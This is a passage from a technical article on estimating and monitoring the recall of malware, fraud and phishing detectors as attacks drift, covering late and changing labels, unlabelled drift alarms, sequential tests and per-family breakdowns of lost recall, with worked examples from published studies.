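|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first detector | 3,600 | 3,300 | 2,340 |
| Only the second detector | 600 | 300 | 140 |
| Both | 5,400 | 5,700 | 5,460 |
| Neither, true number | 400 | 700 | 2,060 |
| Neither, estimate | 400 | 174 | 60 |
| First detector's recall, estimate | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| First detector's true recall | 90% | 90% | 78% |

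Between the last two columns, true recall falls by 12 points but the estimate rises by 2.5. Attacks that escape both detectors are missing from all three counts, so the calculation uses only attacks that at least one detector can still catch. The estimate's standard error is only about 0.2 points, so a team could be very confident in a figure that is almost 20 points too high.

Two detectors are least likely to be independent when they share data or technology. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues followed the verdicts of 65 antivirus engines on VirusTotal for more than a year and found a group of six whose verdicts were nearly identical over time on about 98% of the files. If a team used two of these six engines for capture–recapture, each would have caught nearly everything the other had, so the team would estimate recall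 at close to 100%.

If two detectors specialise in different attacks, they catch few of the same ones, and the estimate of misses is too high. A third detector helps the analyst check for some kinds of dependence between detectors, but it can't reveal attacks that all three miss.

Capture–recapture requires both sources to have had a chance to catch each attack. Customer reports have the advantage of not depending on the features that a model uses, but they can fail this requirement. A cardholder can't dispute a payment that the bank has already stopped, so the two sources may have no overlap to count. Where two detectors tend to miss the same attacks, capture–recapture is more useful as a rough upper limit on recall, which a team can check with a random audit.

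### Labels that arrive late

Without an audit, most teams count a miss when someone reports it, which can take months. Suppose reviewers label flagged attacks within days, but only 30% of missed attacks are reported within one month, 60% within two, 80% within three and 95% within six. The table shows the recall a team would calculate as the labels arrive. It covers two months with 10,000 attacks each, one with a true recall of 90% and the other with 80%.

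| Age of the labels | True recall 90% | True recall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| 2 months | 93.8% | 87.0% |
| 3 months | 91.8% | 83.3% |
| 6 months | 90.5% | 80.8% |

If the first of these was six months ago and the second has just ended, the team's chart will show recall rising from 90.5% to 93.0%, although actual recall has fallen by ten points. If users report misses at once but alerts wait in a long review queue, the bias is reversed, and recall for the latest months looks too low.

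The remedy is to compare the two months when their labels are the same age. One month after the attacks, the older month's recall was 96.8% and the newer month's is 93.0%. This comparison shows the decline but understates it, because most of the misses in both months are still unknown at that stage. If the team knows that only 30% of misses are reported in the first month, it can divide the newer month's 600 reported misses by 0.3 to get a total of 2,000, which gives the correct recall of 80%.

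Both methods assume that misses are discovered as quickly as they used to be, which may not be true if attackers have changed tactics. If only 15% of the newer month's misses were discovered in the first month, the team would know of 300 and calculate a recall of 96.4%, almost the same as the older month's 96.8%. An audit avoids this problem if reviewers can label each input from its content. Waiting longer also helps, except with frauds that nobody ever reports. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that these are counted as genuine payments by default.

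Late labels cause problems in archive studies too, even when the researcher puts the programs in date order. Miller and colleagues tested this with 1.1 million programs that people submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. They retrained a detector every week on earlier programs and tested it on the following week's. They trained one version with the labels available at the time and another with labels from scans made months later, then scored both against the final labels.

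At a 0.5% false positive rate, recall was 72% with the labels available at the time and 91% with later labels. Cross-validation added only about one more point. Sorting the programs by date can therefore leave most of the inflation that people attribute to random splits, if the study still uses later labels. Until someone recognises a new kind of malware, a real detector learns to treat it as benign, whereas the detector in the archive study learns the correct label immediately.

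At a 1% false positive rate, Miller and colleagues measured 76% recall with the labels available at the time and 92% when the detector had the final labels from the start. Faster labelling recovers only part of this difference. Recall rose to 80% when they revealed each program's final label after four weeks, and to 84% when they revealed it after one week.

### Labels that change

Antivirus verdicts tend to change from benign to malicious. Miller and colleagues found that 29.6% of the programs VirusTotal scanned more than once gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost that many. Antivirus companies seem to wait until they are fairly sure before calling a program malicious.

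Recall based on first-day verdicts is likely to be too high, because malware counts as benign until a product recognises it. Miller and colleagues' data included 6,873 malicious programs that every vendor missed when they first appeared. With 80 reviews a day, their detector flagged 44% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Under first-day labels, those correct flags would have counted as false alarms, and the other 56% would not have counted as misses.

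Labels can also change back. Zhu and colleagues scanned 14,423 Windows files every day and found that more than half of the changes in individual engines' verdicts were quickly reversed, usually the next day. When a flag from any one engine was enough to label a file malicious, 42% of the files changed label during the study. Requiring two engines reduced this to 3%. Of the 115 papers Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 104 used the results of a single scan.

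Zhu and colleagues found that individual engines' verdicts don't stabilize even after months. Miller and colleagues still had good reason to wait, because a label can become more accurate without becoming stable. When Zhu and colleagues made disguised versions of known ransomware, the engines detected more of them after about three months than on the first day.

Some labels change because the set of scanners changes. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) tracked a small set of recent apps, ten of them malicious. In the reports for two of the ten, VirusTotal dropped scanners that had correctly flagged the app. *Maat* (2020) found that which scanners give correct labels can depend on the dataset and on when the reports were collected. An analyst comparing apps from January and June should therefore scan each group at the same age and count only scanners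 that appear in both sets of reports.

### Labels that share the detector's mistakes

If a team's only source of labels is its own alerts, the detector caught every known attack, and measured recall is 100%. Adding labels from a similar product doesn't help much. Suppose the detector in the audit example caught 9,000 attacks and missed 1,000, and a product with many of the same weaknesses finds 200 of the missed ones. The team will calculate recall as 9,000 out of 9,200, or 98%, but true recall is 90%.

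A weaker form of this problem arises when researchers label files by counting how many antivirus products flag them. Miller and colleagues note that a vendor's own flag makes a malicious label more likely, so its false alarms can count as correct detections. One solution is to leave out a vendor's verdicts when judging that vendor. Miller and colleagues instead used the same labels for every detector, because removing the vendors' advantage would only have made their own detector look better by comparison. When several engines give nearly identical verdicts, as in the group of six that Zhu and colleagues found, the researcher would have to leave out the whole group.

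Agreement between products also affects which apps enter a test. Kan and colleagues left out apps with one to three detections, which make up about 9% of the AndroZoo archive. Including them could have put some detectors at an unfair disadvantage. But malware that most products miss is probably hard for a new detector too, so excluding it is likely to raise measured recall. If new malware takes longer to reach four detections, the exclusion will also remove more of it from the most recent months and hide some of the decline in recall.

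Researchers can avoid relying on vendors' labels by creating the test cases themselves. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, set up their own phishing websites, so they knew the correct label for each one. Even the best vendors missed 30% of the sites. A team can test its own detector in the same way and estimate its recall immediately, but only for the kinds of attack it creates.

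## Can unlabelled data show that recall has fallen?

Labels take time and money to collect, while unlabelled inputs arrive immediately at no extra cost. A drift alarm calculates a statistic from recent inputs and warns the team when it crosses a threshold. As *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) explains, early alarms tracked a model's errors, but deployed models usually lack labels when the check runs, so the statistic must be calculated from the inputs alone.

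Such an alarm can show that the inputs have changed. The team also has to assume something about how attacks have changed before it can conclude that recall has fallen.

### Comparing two windows

The simplest alarm compares recent inputs with a reference window, often the training data. It may make a histogram of each feature in both windows and calculate the Hellinger distance between them. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of inputs in bin i, the distance for one feature is

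√[ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ],

which is 0 for identical histograms and √2 for histograms with no overlap. The alarm then averages the distances over all features. Other alarms compare the detector's scores instead, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

These tests work only if harmful changes alter the statistic noticeably and harmless ones mostly don't. Neither is likely when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, with 10,000 attacks in a million inputs, recall falls from 90% to 45% when just 4,500 inputs, or 0.45% of the total, move below the threshold. If nothing else changes, the largest gap between the two score distributions is at most 0.0045, and each window would need about 180,000 inputs for that gap to be significant at the 5% level. With windows that large, trivial changes in benign inputs could also be statistically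 significant.

Counting alerts is much more sensitive, because all the lost detections come from that small group. Alerts fall from about 100 to 55 in every 10,000 inputs, far more than chance would explain. But alerts would fall just as much if there were half as many attacks.

### Margin density

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, tried to reduce false alarms by watching only the inputs that the classifier finds difficult. Their algorithm, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), works as follows:

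1. The team trains a classifier on labelled data. Cross-validation gives the usual share of inputs in its uncertain region, its usual accuracy, and the standard deviation of each.
2. For each new input, MD3 records S = 1 if the input falls in the uncertain region and S = 0 if it doesn't. For a linear support vector machine, which places a band between the two classes, the uncertain region is that band. For other classifiers, MD3 can use 20 decision trees, each trained on a random half of the features, and count an input as uncertain if the trees' average probability of either class is between 25% and 75%.
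3. MD3 updates a running average, MDₜ = λMDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)Sₜ, where λ = (N − 1)/N. A larger N makes the average smoother but slower to react.
4. If the average moves more than a set number of standard deviations from its usual value, in either direction, MD3 requests labels for the next N inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic used two standard deviations.
5. If accuracy on those inputs has also fallen by more than that number of its own standard deviations, the team retrains the classifier on them. Otherwise the alarm was false, and the team discards the labels.

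MD3 doesn't respond to many harmless changes because they happen far from the classifier's boundary. If newsletters start to look even less like spam, they move further from the boundary and never enter the uncertain region. A change in a feature that the classifier doesn't use has no effect on its confidence either. The table shows four simulated changes, with the Hellinger distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

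| Simulated change | Rise in error rate | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Equal shift towards the boundary | 0.05 | +0.42 | 0.58 |
| Shift in an irrelevant feature | 0 | +0.02 | 0.27 |
| Shift in all features at once | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

The Hellinger distance is the same for the first two shifts, although only the second did any harm. Margin density separates them clearly. But in the last case the shifted inputs were outside the uncertain region, so margin density barely changed even though the error rate rose by 50 percentage points. Sethi and Kantardzic considered such drastic changes rare in practice.

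This failure matters a great deal for a detector, though, because recall can fall while margin density stays the same. Attacks that the classifier confidently calls malicious and attacks that it confidently calls benign are both outside the uncertain region, so margin density doesn't change if attacks go from the first group to the second. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledged in their later work on adversarial drift, which introduced Predict-Detect, that common alarms, including MD3, can miss some drift.

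Rare attacks are also hard to notice among the inputs the detector is uncertain about. If 5% of inputs are normally uncertain, a window of 500 contains about 25 uncertain inputs, give or take 5. In the example where recall halves, the newly missed attacks would add only about two more, even if all of them were uncertain.

MD3 did well on four security datasets whose inputs change over time. The table compares the accuracy of a classifier that was never updated with that of classifiers retrained after three kinds of alarm. MD3 and the Hellinger alarm need labels only after they detect possible drift, while the last alarm needs a label for every input.

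| Dataset | Never updated | MD3 with a support vector machine | Hellinger alarm | Alarm with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 87.3% | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| Phishing websites | 86.9% | 91.7% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Network intrusions | 79.6% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 90.1% |

Sethi and Kantardzic counted two false alarms for MD3 across the four datasets and seven for the Hellinger alarm. MD3 required labels for 5% to 19% of the inputs that arrived after the initial training data. These results show that margin density can prompt retraining at useful times when the drift is large. They don't show how MD3 affects recall, because accuracy counts false positives and missed attacks together.

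### Rejecting strange inputs

A detector can also leave inputs unclassified when they look unlike anything in its labelled data. Conformal prediction, which *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses for monitoring, can measure how unusual an input is. It scores how strange the input would be if it had a particular label, then compares that score with the scores of labelled calibration inputs to get a p-value. If 4 of 99 calibration emails are stranger than a new one and none tie with it, the p-value is a random number between 4% and 5%.

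The detector calculates one p-value for "benign" and another for "malicious". If both are below, say, 1%, the email fits neither label, and the detector can send it to a reviewer. A rise in the share of emails that fit neither label then works as a drift alarm.

Even without drift, the p-value for the correct label will be below 1% for about 1% of inputs, so the detector may reject up to 10,000 emails in a million, as many as there are attacks in the example. The alarm also works only if new attacks look unusual under both labels. Malware from an unfamiliar family may well look unusual under both, but an attack that closely resembles ordinary mail will have an ordinary p-value for "benign", and the detector will let it through.

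### Estimating prevalence from the alert rate

Another approach is to assume label shift, which means that the shares of malicious and benign inputs may change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses this assumption to detect changes in those shares from unlabelled data.

If the assumption holds, a detector's recall r and false positive rate f are still what they were in testing. The team can then solve the earlier formula for the alert rate to find prevalence:

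π = (alert rate − f) / (r − f).

Suppose testing gave a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the detector now flags 0.549% of inputs. The estimated prevalence is (0.00549 − 0.001) / (0.90 − 0.001), or 0.5%. Since prevalence used to be 1%, the team concludes that attacks have halved and that the detector is missing about 500 attacks per million inputs.

But if prevalence is still 1% and recall has fallen to 0.45, the detector flags 0.45% of inputs correctly and 0.099% by mistake, for the same total of 0.549%. The team would mistake evasion for a decline in attacks, while the detector missed 5,500 attacks. This method cannot reveal a fall in recall because it assumes recall has not changed.

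In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) doubt that the label shift assumption is realistic even in medicine. A flu season changes how many people are ill, but mutations and partly effective vaccines can also change the symptoms. The assumption is even harder to defend for malware or fraud, because attackers have a reason to change how their attacks look.

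A team can partially check the assumption by looking at the whole distribution of scores. If attacks had only halved, the new histogram would be a mixture of the old malicious and benign histograms in different proportions. A cluster of missed attacks just below the threshold would make that mixture fit poorly.

But a good fit doesn't confirm the assumption. If 5,000 of the 10,000 attacks come to look exactly like benign inputs, the detector flags about five of them and 4,500 of the other attacks, so its recall is 45%. But the histogram is the same as it would be in a month with only 5,000 attacks.

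### Estimates from the model's confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a classifier's accuracy from how confident it is. The method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses labelled data to set a confidence cutoff so that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new, unlabelled inputs below the same cutoff is the estimated error rate on the new data. In tests on image and language benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

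In the starting month of the example, the detector makes 1,990 errors in a million inputs (1,000 missed attacks and 990 false alarms), so ATC would set the cutoff to leave 0.199% of inputs below it. When recall halves, the true error rate rises to 0.649%. But if the detector labels the newly missed attacks benign with high confidence, they're above the cutoff, and the estimated error rate doesn't rise. Accuracy is also a poor measure of recall here, since it falls only from 99.80% to 99.35%.

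The team could instead use the detector's probabilities to estimate missed attacks. If the probabilities are calibrated, a tenth of the inputs with a 10% probability are malicious, and the probabilities of all unflagged inputs add up to the expected number of misses. This fails for the same reason as ATC. If the detector gives each of the 4,500 newly missed attacks a probability of 0.1%, they add only 4.5 to the estimate. Garg and colleagues note that deep models calibrated on old data are generally not calibrated on new data.

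### One alert rate, three recalls

Suppose the team knows everything about last month's inputs and labels, but has only the inputs for this month. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, the team can determine this month's accuracy only if this information and the team's assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between this month's inputs and labels. So no single method can work for every kind of shift.

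How to interpret the alert rate in the example depends heavily on the assumption. The table gives three interpretations of the same 5,490 alerts per million inputs.

| Assumption | Attacks | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each class looks as it did before | 4,994 | 4,495 | 499 | 90% |
| Flagged and unflagged inputs are each as likely to be malicious as before | 5,950 | 4,946 | 1,005 | 83% |
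| Prevalence and the false positive rate are the same as before | 10,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 45% |

The second row is a simple case of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. More unlabelled data would make the estimate of the alert rate more precise, but would not help the team decide which row applies.

A change in the labelling relation may not affect the inputs. In the earlier example, a platform bans a kind of advert that its detector passes. If the platform receives 10,000 attacks a month, of which the detector catches 9,000, and 5,000 of the newly banned adverts, recall drops from 90% to 60% while every feature, score and alert count stays the same. The same would happen if fraudsters replaced the honest advertisers and submitted identical adverts. No alarm that uses only these features, scores and counts could detect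 either change.

### Checking again and again

If a team runs an independent test each week with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Tests that reuse earlier data are not independent, but repeating them also raises the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among all the year's tests would keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it would make real changes harder to detect.

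Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that a team can check after every new label. They first use labelled data from before deployment to calculate U, an upper confidence bound on the model's normal error rate. As new labels arrive, they calculate L, a lower bound on its average error rate since deployment. This bound is wide enough to allow for any number of checks. The alarm goes off when

L > U + ε,

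where ε is the increase that the team is willing to tolerate. The team can choose a limit, such as 5%, on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the test runs.

The test also raises no alarm when a change doesn't increase errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on distorted images of handwritten digits. Some distortions barely increased the classifier's errors. Shifting the digits increased them most, though it would hardly affect a person's ability to read them.

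A team can apply the test to recall by counting only malicious inputs, which makes the error rate the false negative rate. But the average error rate since deployment changes slowly. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks for a year, then 30%, with the same number of attacks each month. Its average miss rate takes four months to reach 15%, so a test with a tolerance of five percentage points would usually take longer than that to raise an alarm. To react faster, the team can start a new test at every point in time, as Podkopaev and Ramdas describe. This guarantees a minimum average time before a false alarm, but no longer limits the probability of ever having one.

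Smaller losses also take longer to confirm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay for such a test depends inversely on how much the error rate has risen. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method meant to shorten the delay while controlling false alarms.

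Prinster and colleagues use a different sequential test, called a conformal martingale, which works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new conformal p-value. When nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so she can't expect to make money. A bet on low values might multiply her money by 1.5 − p, which is 1.48 for a p-value of 0.02 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.9. Twelve p-values of 0.02 in a row would leave her with about $110. If nothing has changed, the chance that her money ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, so the team can set the alarm at $100.

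An ordinary conformal martingale also raises alarms over harmless changes. WATCH reduces these alarms by reweighting the calibration data when the mix of inputs changes. In simulated changes to the relation between inputs and labels, it also raised alarms sooner than Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. On medical spending data, it took 116 observations on average, compared with 537 for the older test.

WATCH's main test needs true labels, because its strangeness score measures how far a prediction was from the correct answer. Prinster and colleagues compare it with a second martingale, which uses only the inputs, to diagnose the cause of an alarm. If only the main test raises an alarm, they conclude that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. A team without labels could run only the second martingale, which would raise no alarm in that case.

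*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. The adapted test raises an alarm when the share of inputs with a high predicted error rises too far. The predictions can be fairly crude. In simulations with housing, bike-hire, credit and health data, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. Even so, usually at least three-quarters of the inputs it marked as high-error were correctly marked, and it found between 40% and 90% of the true high-error inputs.

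This test controls its own false alarms only if inputs that the second model wrongly marks as high-error don't become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found that realistic data violated this condition only slightly. But even when the condition holds, the test can overlook missed attacks that the second model takes for correct decisions. The second model also has to learn from labelled errors, which are mostly the detector's false alarms because reviewers mainly label what the detector flags. It would therefore probably learn to predict false alarms much better than misses.

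### When and where to audit

An alarm is most useful for deciding when to audit and which inputs to review. After alerts fell from 9,990 to 5,490, a random sample of 2,000 unflagged inputs should contain about one attack if attacks have halved, or about 11 if recall has halved. The alarm can prompt this review well before the next scheduled audit.

Unlabelled data can also show where a few labels would be most informative. Suppose 9,700 inputs normally score just below the threshold each month, including 800 attacks, and this month 14,200 do. If the extra inputs are all attacks, 37% of this group is malicious, compared with under 6% if they are all benign. Reviewing a hundred inputs from the group would be enough to distinguish the two cases. Reviewers could do the same with inputs in MD3's uncertain region or with those that a conformal detector rejected.

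Attacks that the detector confidently classifies as benign may not appear in any of these groups, so the team should continue its regular random audits even when no alarm has fired.

False alarms also lead to unnecessary labelling, which is expensive. Sethi and Kantardzic estimated that labelling just 0.5% of Twitter's 500 million daily posts would cost $50,000 a day and occupy 350 workers. They also warned that experts lose trust in an alarm that repeatedly triggers unnecessary reviews. A team can limit the expense by checking a small random sample after each alarm and paying for a full audit only if the sample contains more attacks than usual.

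## Which inputs account for the lost recall?

Suppose two audits show that a frozen detector's recall has fallen from 86% to 67.5%. Each type of attack may have become harder to catch, or a type the detector never caught well may have become more common. A team can tell how much each change contributed if its reviewers also record the type of every attack, such as the malware family or the fraud scheme.

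### Splitting the loss by attack type

Let wₖ be type k's share of all attacks and rₖ the detector's recall on that type. Overall recall is the sum of wₖrₖ over all types. If Δ stands for the change between two periods and a bar for the average of the two, the change in overall recall is

ΔR = Σ r̄ₖΔwₖ + Σ w̄ₖΔrₖ.

The first sum is the effect of changes in composition, and the second is the effect of changes in recall within types. Here is an example with two types.

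| | Share before | Share after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80% | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Type B | 20% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| All attacks | 100% | 100% | 86% | 67.5% |

The composition part is (0.925 × −0.30) + (0.475 × 0.30) = −0.135. The within-type part is (0.65 × −0.05) + (0.35 × −0.05) = −0.05. Of the 18.5 points lost, 13.5 came from the change in mix and 5 from lower recall on each type. Even if the detector had kept its old recall on both types, overall recall would have fallen to 72.5%.

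The averages matter when recall falls more on one type than on the other. Suppose recall on type A stays at 95% but recall on type B falls from 50% to 30%, for a total loss of 23.5 points. Changing the mix first and the recalls second attributes 13.5 points to composition and 10 to lower recall. The opposite order attributes 19.5 and 4. Neither order is more correct, and the formula averages the two, giving 16.5 and 7.

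The terms for single types in the first sum are easy to misread. In the original example, type B's term is +0.1425, which seems to imply that a surge in hard-to-catch attacks raised recall. The analyst can fix this by subtracting the average overall recall, 0.7675, from each r̄ₖ. The total stays the same because the changes in share add up to zero, but type A's decline now accounts for 4.7 points of the loss and type B's growth for 8.8.

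The result also depends on how finely reviewers divide the attacks. Suppose type B has two variants, and the detector catches 60% of the first and 40% of the second. If the second variant grows from half of type B to three quarters, recall on type B falls from 50% to 45%, although recall on each variant is unchanged. This is a within-type loss if type B counts as one type, but composition change if the variants count as separate types. If every distinct file were its own type, the whole loss would be composition change, because a frozen model always gives the same file the same score. The team should therefore define its types before looking at the results.

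The within-type part is usually harder to measure. If reviewers label 200 randomly chosen type B attacks from each period, the standard error of the change in recall is about five points, as large as the change. With 200 attacks of all types from each period, the rise in type B's share from 20% to 50% would be easy to detect. When the labels come from an audit, the analyst also needs to apply the sampling weights. Otherwise, the types the detector catches most often will seem more common than they are.

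### Two families of Android malware

In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), Chow, Kan and colleagues looked for the malware families behind the decline on Transcendent, the dataset of Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a linear classifier on the first six months of data, using Drebin's features, and froze it. They then compared this base model with "oracle" models, which had training data that no deployed detector could have had.

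For each later month, they split the apps in half and kept one half for testing. One oracle trained on the original six months plus the other half, both malicious and benign. A second oracle trained on the same data without that month's benign apps. The gap between the base model and the first oracle measures how much performance the base model loses because it wasn't trained on current apps. The gap between the two oracles measures how much training on the current benign apps contributes.

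The two oracles had nearly the same F1 throughout, so knowing the current benign apps made little difference. This is compatible with Kamol and colleagues' finding that benign apps had changed more than malware, because benign apps can change a great deal without crossing a detector's decision boundary. The two studies also cover different years and features.

To find the malware responsible, Chow and colleagues picked the three months in which the first oracle's lead over the base model grew most. For each month, they counted the apps from each family that the oracle caught and the base model missed. The difference came from a single family, Airpush, in month 25, and from Airpush and Dnotua in months 31 and 52.

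Dnotua had no samples in the first six months, so the base model had never trained on it. When Chow and colleagues added later Dnotua samples to the original training data, detection improved substantially. Some drops in F1 remained, which they attribute partly to Airpush, a family that was in the training data from the start but whose later apps looked different.

To examine change within families, they trained a separate classifier on each family's early samples, along with benign apps, and tested it on later samples of every family. For Dnotua, the early samples came from the first months in which it was common. The table shows recall on each family.

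| Trained on | Dowgin | Dnotua | Kuguo | Airpush | Revmob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowgin | 84% | 1% | 94% | 1% | 2% |
| Dnotua | 54% | 99% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| Kuguo | 61% | 1% | 37% | 19% | 7% |
| Airpush | 3% | 0% | 3% | 51% | 3% |
| Revmob | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% |

Revmob and Dnotua barely changed in ways that affected the classifier. Airpush changed a lot, and a model trained on its early samples caught only half of the later ones. Kuguo seems to have changed even more, but a model trained on early Dowgin samples caught 94% of later Kuguo apps because the two families are very similar. A detector trained on both would have lost little recall when Kuguo changed. By contrast, none of the other four families helped a model detect Dnotua.

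Chow and colleagues kept only the five largest of the dataset's 177 malware families. They checked that F1 declined similarly on the reduced data, but the smaller families could still account for some of the original loss. Their oracle comparisons also use F1 and don't divide the decline into points of recall as the formula above does. Two halves of one month probably contain some nearly identical apps, which would make the oracles look better than a model that was merely up to date.

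The method also requires a family label for every malicious app. Chow and colleagues obtained theirs by rescanning the whole dataset and running the antivirus results through AVClass2, a tool that extracts family names. This would be much harder for a team with a live detector, because the malware the detector misses is often malware nobody has identified yet. Chow and colleagues also warn that an analysis like theirs can explain a bias in how the dataset was collected. If an archive suddenly took in many Dnotua apps from a new source, the family would seem to surge even if its share of real attacks stayed the same.

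### New features or familiar ones

A new malware family may call functions or contact web addresses that were absent from the training data. A detector with a fixed feature list can't register these, so an outdated list could explain the decay. *Is It Overkill?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021.

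The experiment compared three neural networks. The first was trained on three months of data and then frozen. The second was retrained every month on the latest three months of data, but always used the 20,000 features selected at the start. The third was retrained on the same schedule, with 20,000 features selected again each time.

The frozen model decayed, while the two retrained models had almost identical F1 scores for nearly seven years. The one with the old features did slightly better towards the end. The number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million as apps acquired new ones, and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in any app at the end of 2021. The remaining old features were enough as long as the model could learn new weights for them.

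Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. The frozen model's F1 dropped by 17% in early 2018, but the creators of the dataset, EMBER, had deliberately included harder malware in the 2018 portion. Some of the apparent drift therefore came from their choice of samples.

Updating the features did help when the labels were poor. DroidEvolver, an Android detector, had an F1 of about 0.6 to 0.7 when it learned from its own verdicts, and new features raised it. When Chen and colleagues gave it correct labels, its F1 was above 0.8 with or without new features.

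They conclude that shifts in existing features are the main cause of decay. However, the experiment shows what a team needs for retraining, not which attacks a frozen model misses. A new family can lower recall by combining familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

A completely new malware family can cause a loss of recall that retraining fixes without adding features, as happened with Dnotua. The first oracle recognised Dnotua mainly by two features, a Google Tag Manager web address and a function that starts a background service. Each appears in about 88% of Dnotua apps. Neither is malicious in itself, and the web address also appears in 39% of benign apps. The base model already had both features but gave them almost no weight. Retraining on fresh labels would have led the model to give them more weight.

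### Change within a family

An analyst who sees a decline like Airpush's can find out what changed inside the family by describing it with readable rules at different times and comparing the rules. Two studies from 2026 use this method.

Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, studied six families of Windows malware. In each time window, they trained a decision tree to separate a family from benign programs or from another family, and converted the tree into rules. They measured how much the importance of each feature had changed since the previous window. Only one configuration, a version of this measure with two-month windows, was positively correlated with falls in accuracy for every pair of families. However, no method was best for all pairs, and each correlation was calculated from a small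 number of windows.

If a rule about a program's imported libraries disappears and a rule about its file structure takes its place, an analyst knows which features to examine. But the change may have nothing to do with evasion. Kalný and colleagues cite a 2012 classification by Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia that gives several reasons why a malware family changes, including developers fixing bugs, adding functions, moving to new compilers and libraries, and trying to evade detection. Singh and colleagues found no significant drift in the few families they studied, although they looked only at static features.

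In *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, Jurečková and Jureček (2026) also used six Windows families, but they created the change themselves. They used an automated tool to modify existing malware and kept only the modified samples that got past a detector. They learned one set of rules from the original samples and another from the modified ones, then calculated how often the two sets gave different results for the same program. If that rate exceeded a threshold, they concluded that the family had drifted.

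The method was correct in 92% of 480 trials, but this is weak evidence of how well it would detect ordinary change, because every modified sample had already evaded a detector. Jurečková and Jureček also set the threshold halfway between the average disagreement within the original samples and the average disagreement between original and modified samples. A team watching a real family could not set the threshold this way, because it would not have examples of the family's future versions.

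### Comparing only what both periods share

An analyst without family labels can compare the inputs themselves. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in a model's errors between a change in the inputs, P(x), and a change in the labelling relation, P(y|x). We can compare how two periods label an input only if that input occurs in both. They therefore define a shared population that gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both periods. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new densities, the density of the shared population is proportional to

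p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

To estimate it, the analyst trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If there are equal numbers of each, an old input's weight is its estimated probability of being new, and a new input's weight is its estimated probability of being old. Inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to the right period therefore get little weight.

The analyst then calculates four error rates: on the old data, on the old data reweighted to match the shared population, on the new data reweighted the same way, and on the new data. The difference between the second and third rates is the effect of the change in labelling. The other two differences are effects of the change in inputs. The difference between the first and second rates is large if familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, and the difference between the third and fourth is large if the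 model does badly on inputs that used to be rare or absent.

Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where they trained it, but for only 61% in Maryland. They attributed 6.3 points of the loss to the labelling relation, with a standard error of about one point, and 2.1 points to the inputs. They had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland are better educated on average, so people who looked identical to the model had different chances of being employed in the two states. When they added education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

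The method works for measures that average over individual inputs, such as accuracy and recall, but not for F1. In the earlier example of a platform that bans a type of advert, the inputs are the same before and after the ban, so the analyst would correctly attribute all the extra errors to the labelling relation.

For recall at a fixed policy, though, the labelling term is always zero, because recall uses only malicious inputs, whose label can't change, and a frozen model gives the same score to the same input. Cai and colleagues allow the analyst to replace x with something coarser, such as metadata. If the analyst uses the attack family, the middle term becomes the change in recall within families.

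Suppose that in the later period, types A and B each make up 40% of attacks and a new type, C, makes up the other 20%. Recall is 90% on A, 45% on B and 10% on C. The shared population can't include C because C didn't exist in the earlier period.

| Population | Type A | Type B | Type C | Recall by type from | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 80% | 20% | 0% | Old period | 86% |
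| Shared population | 67% | 33% | 0% | Old period | 80% |
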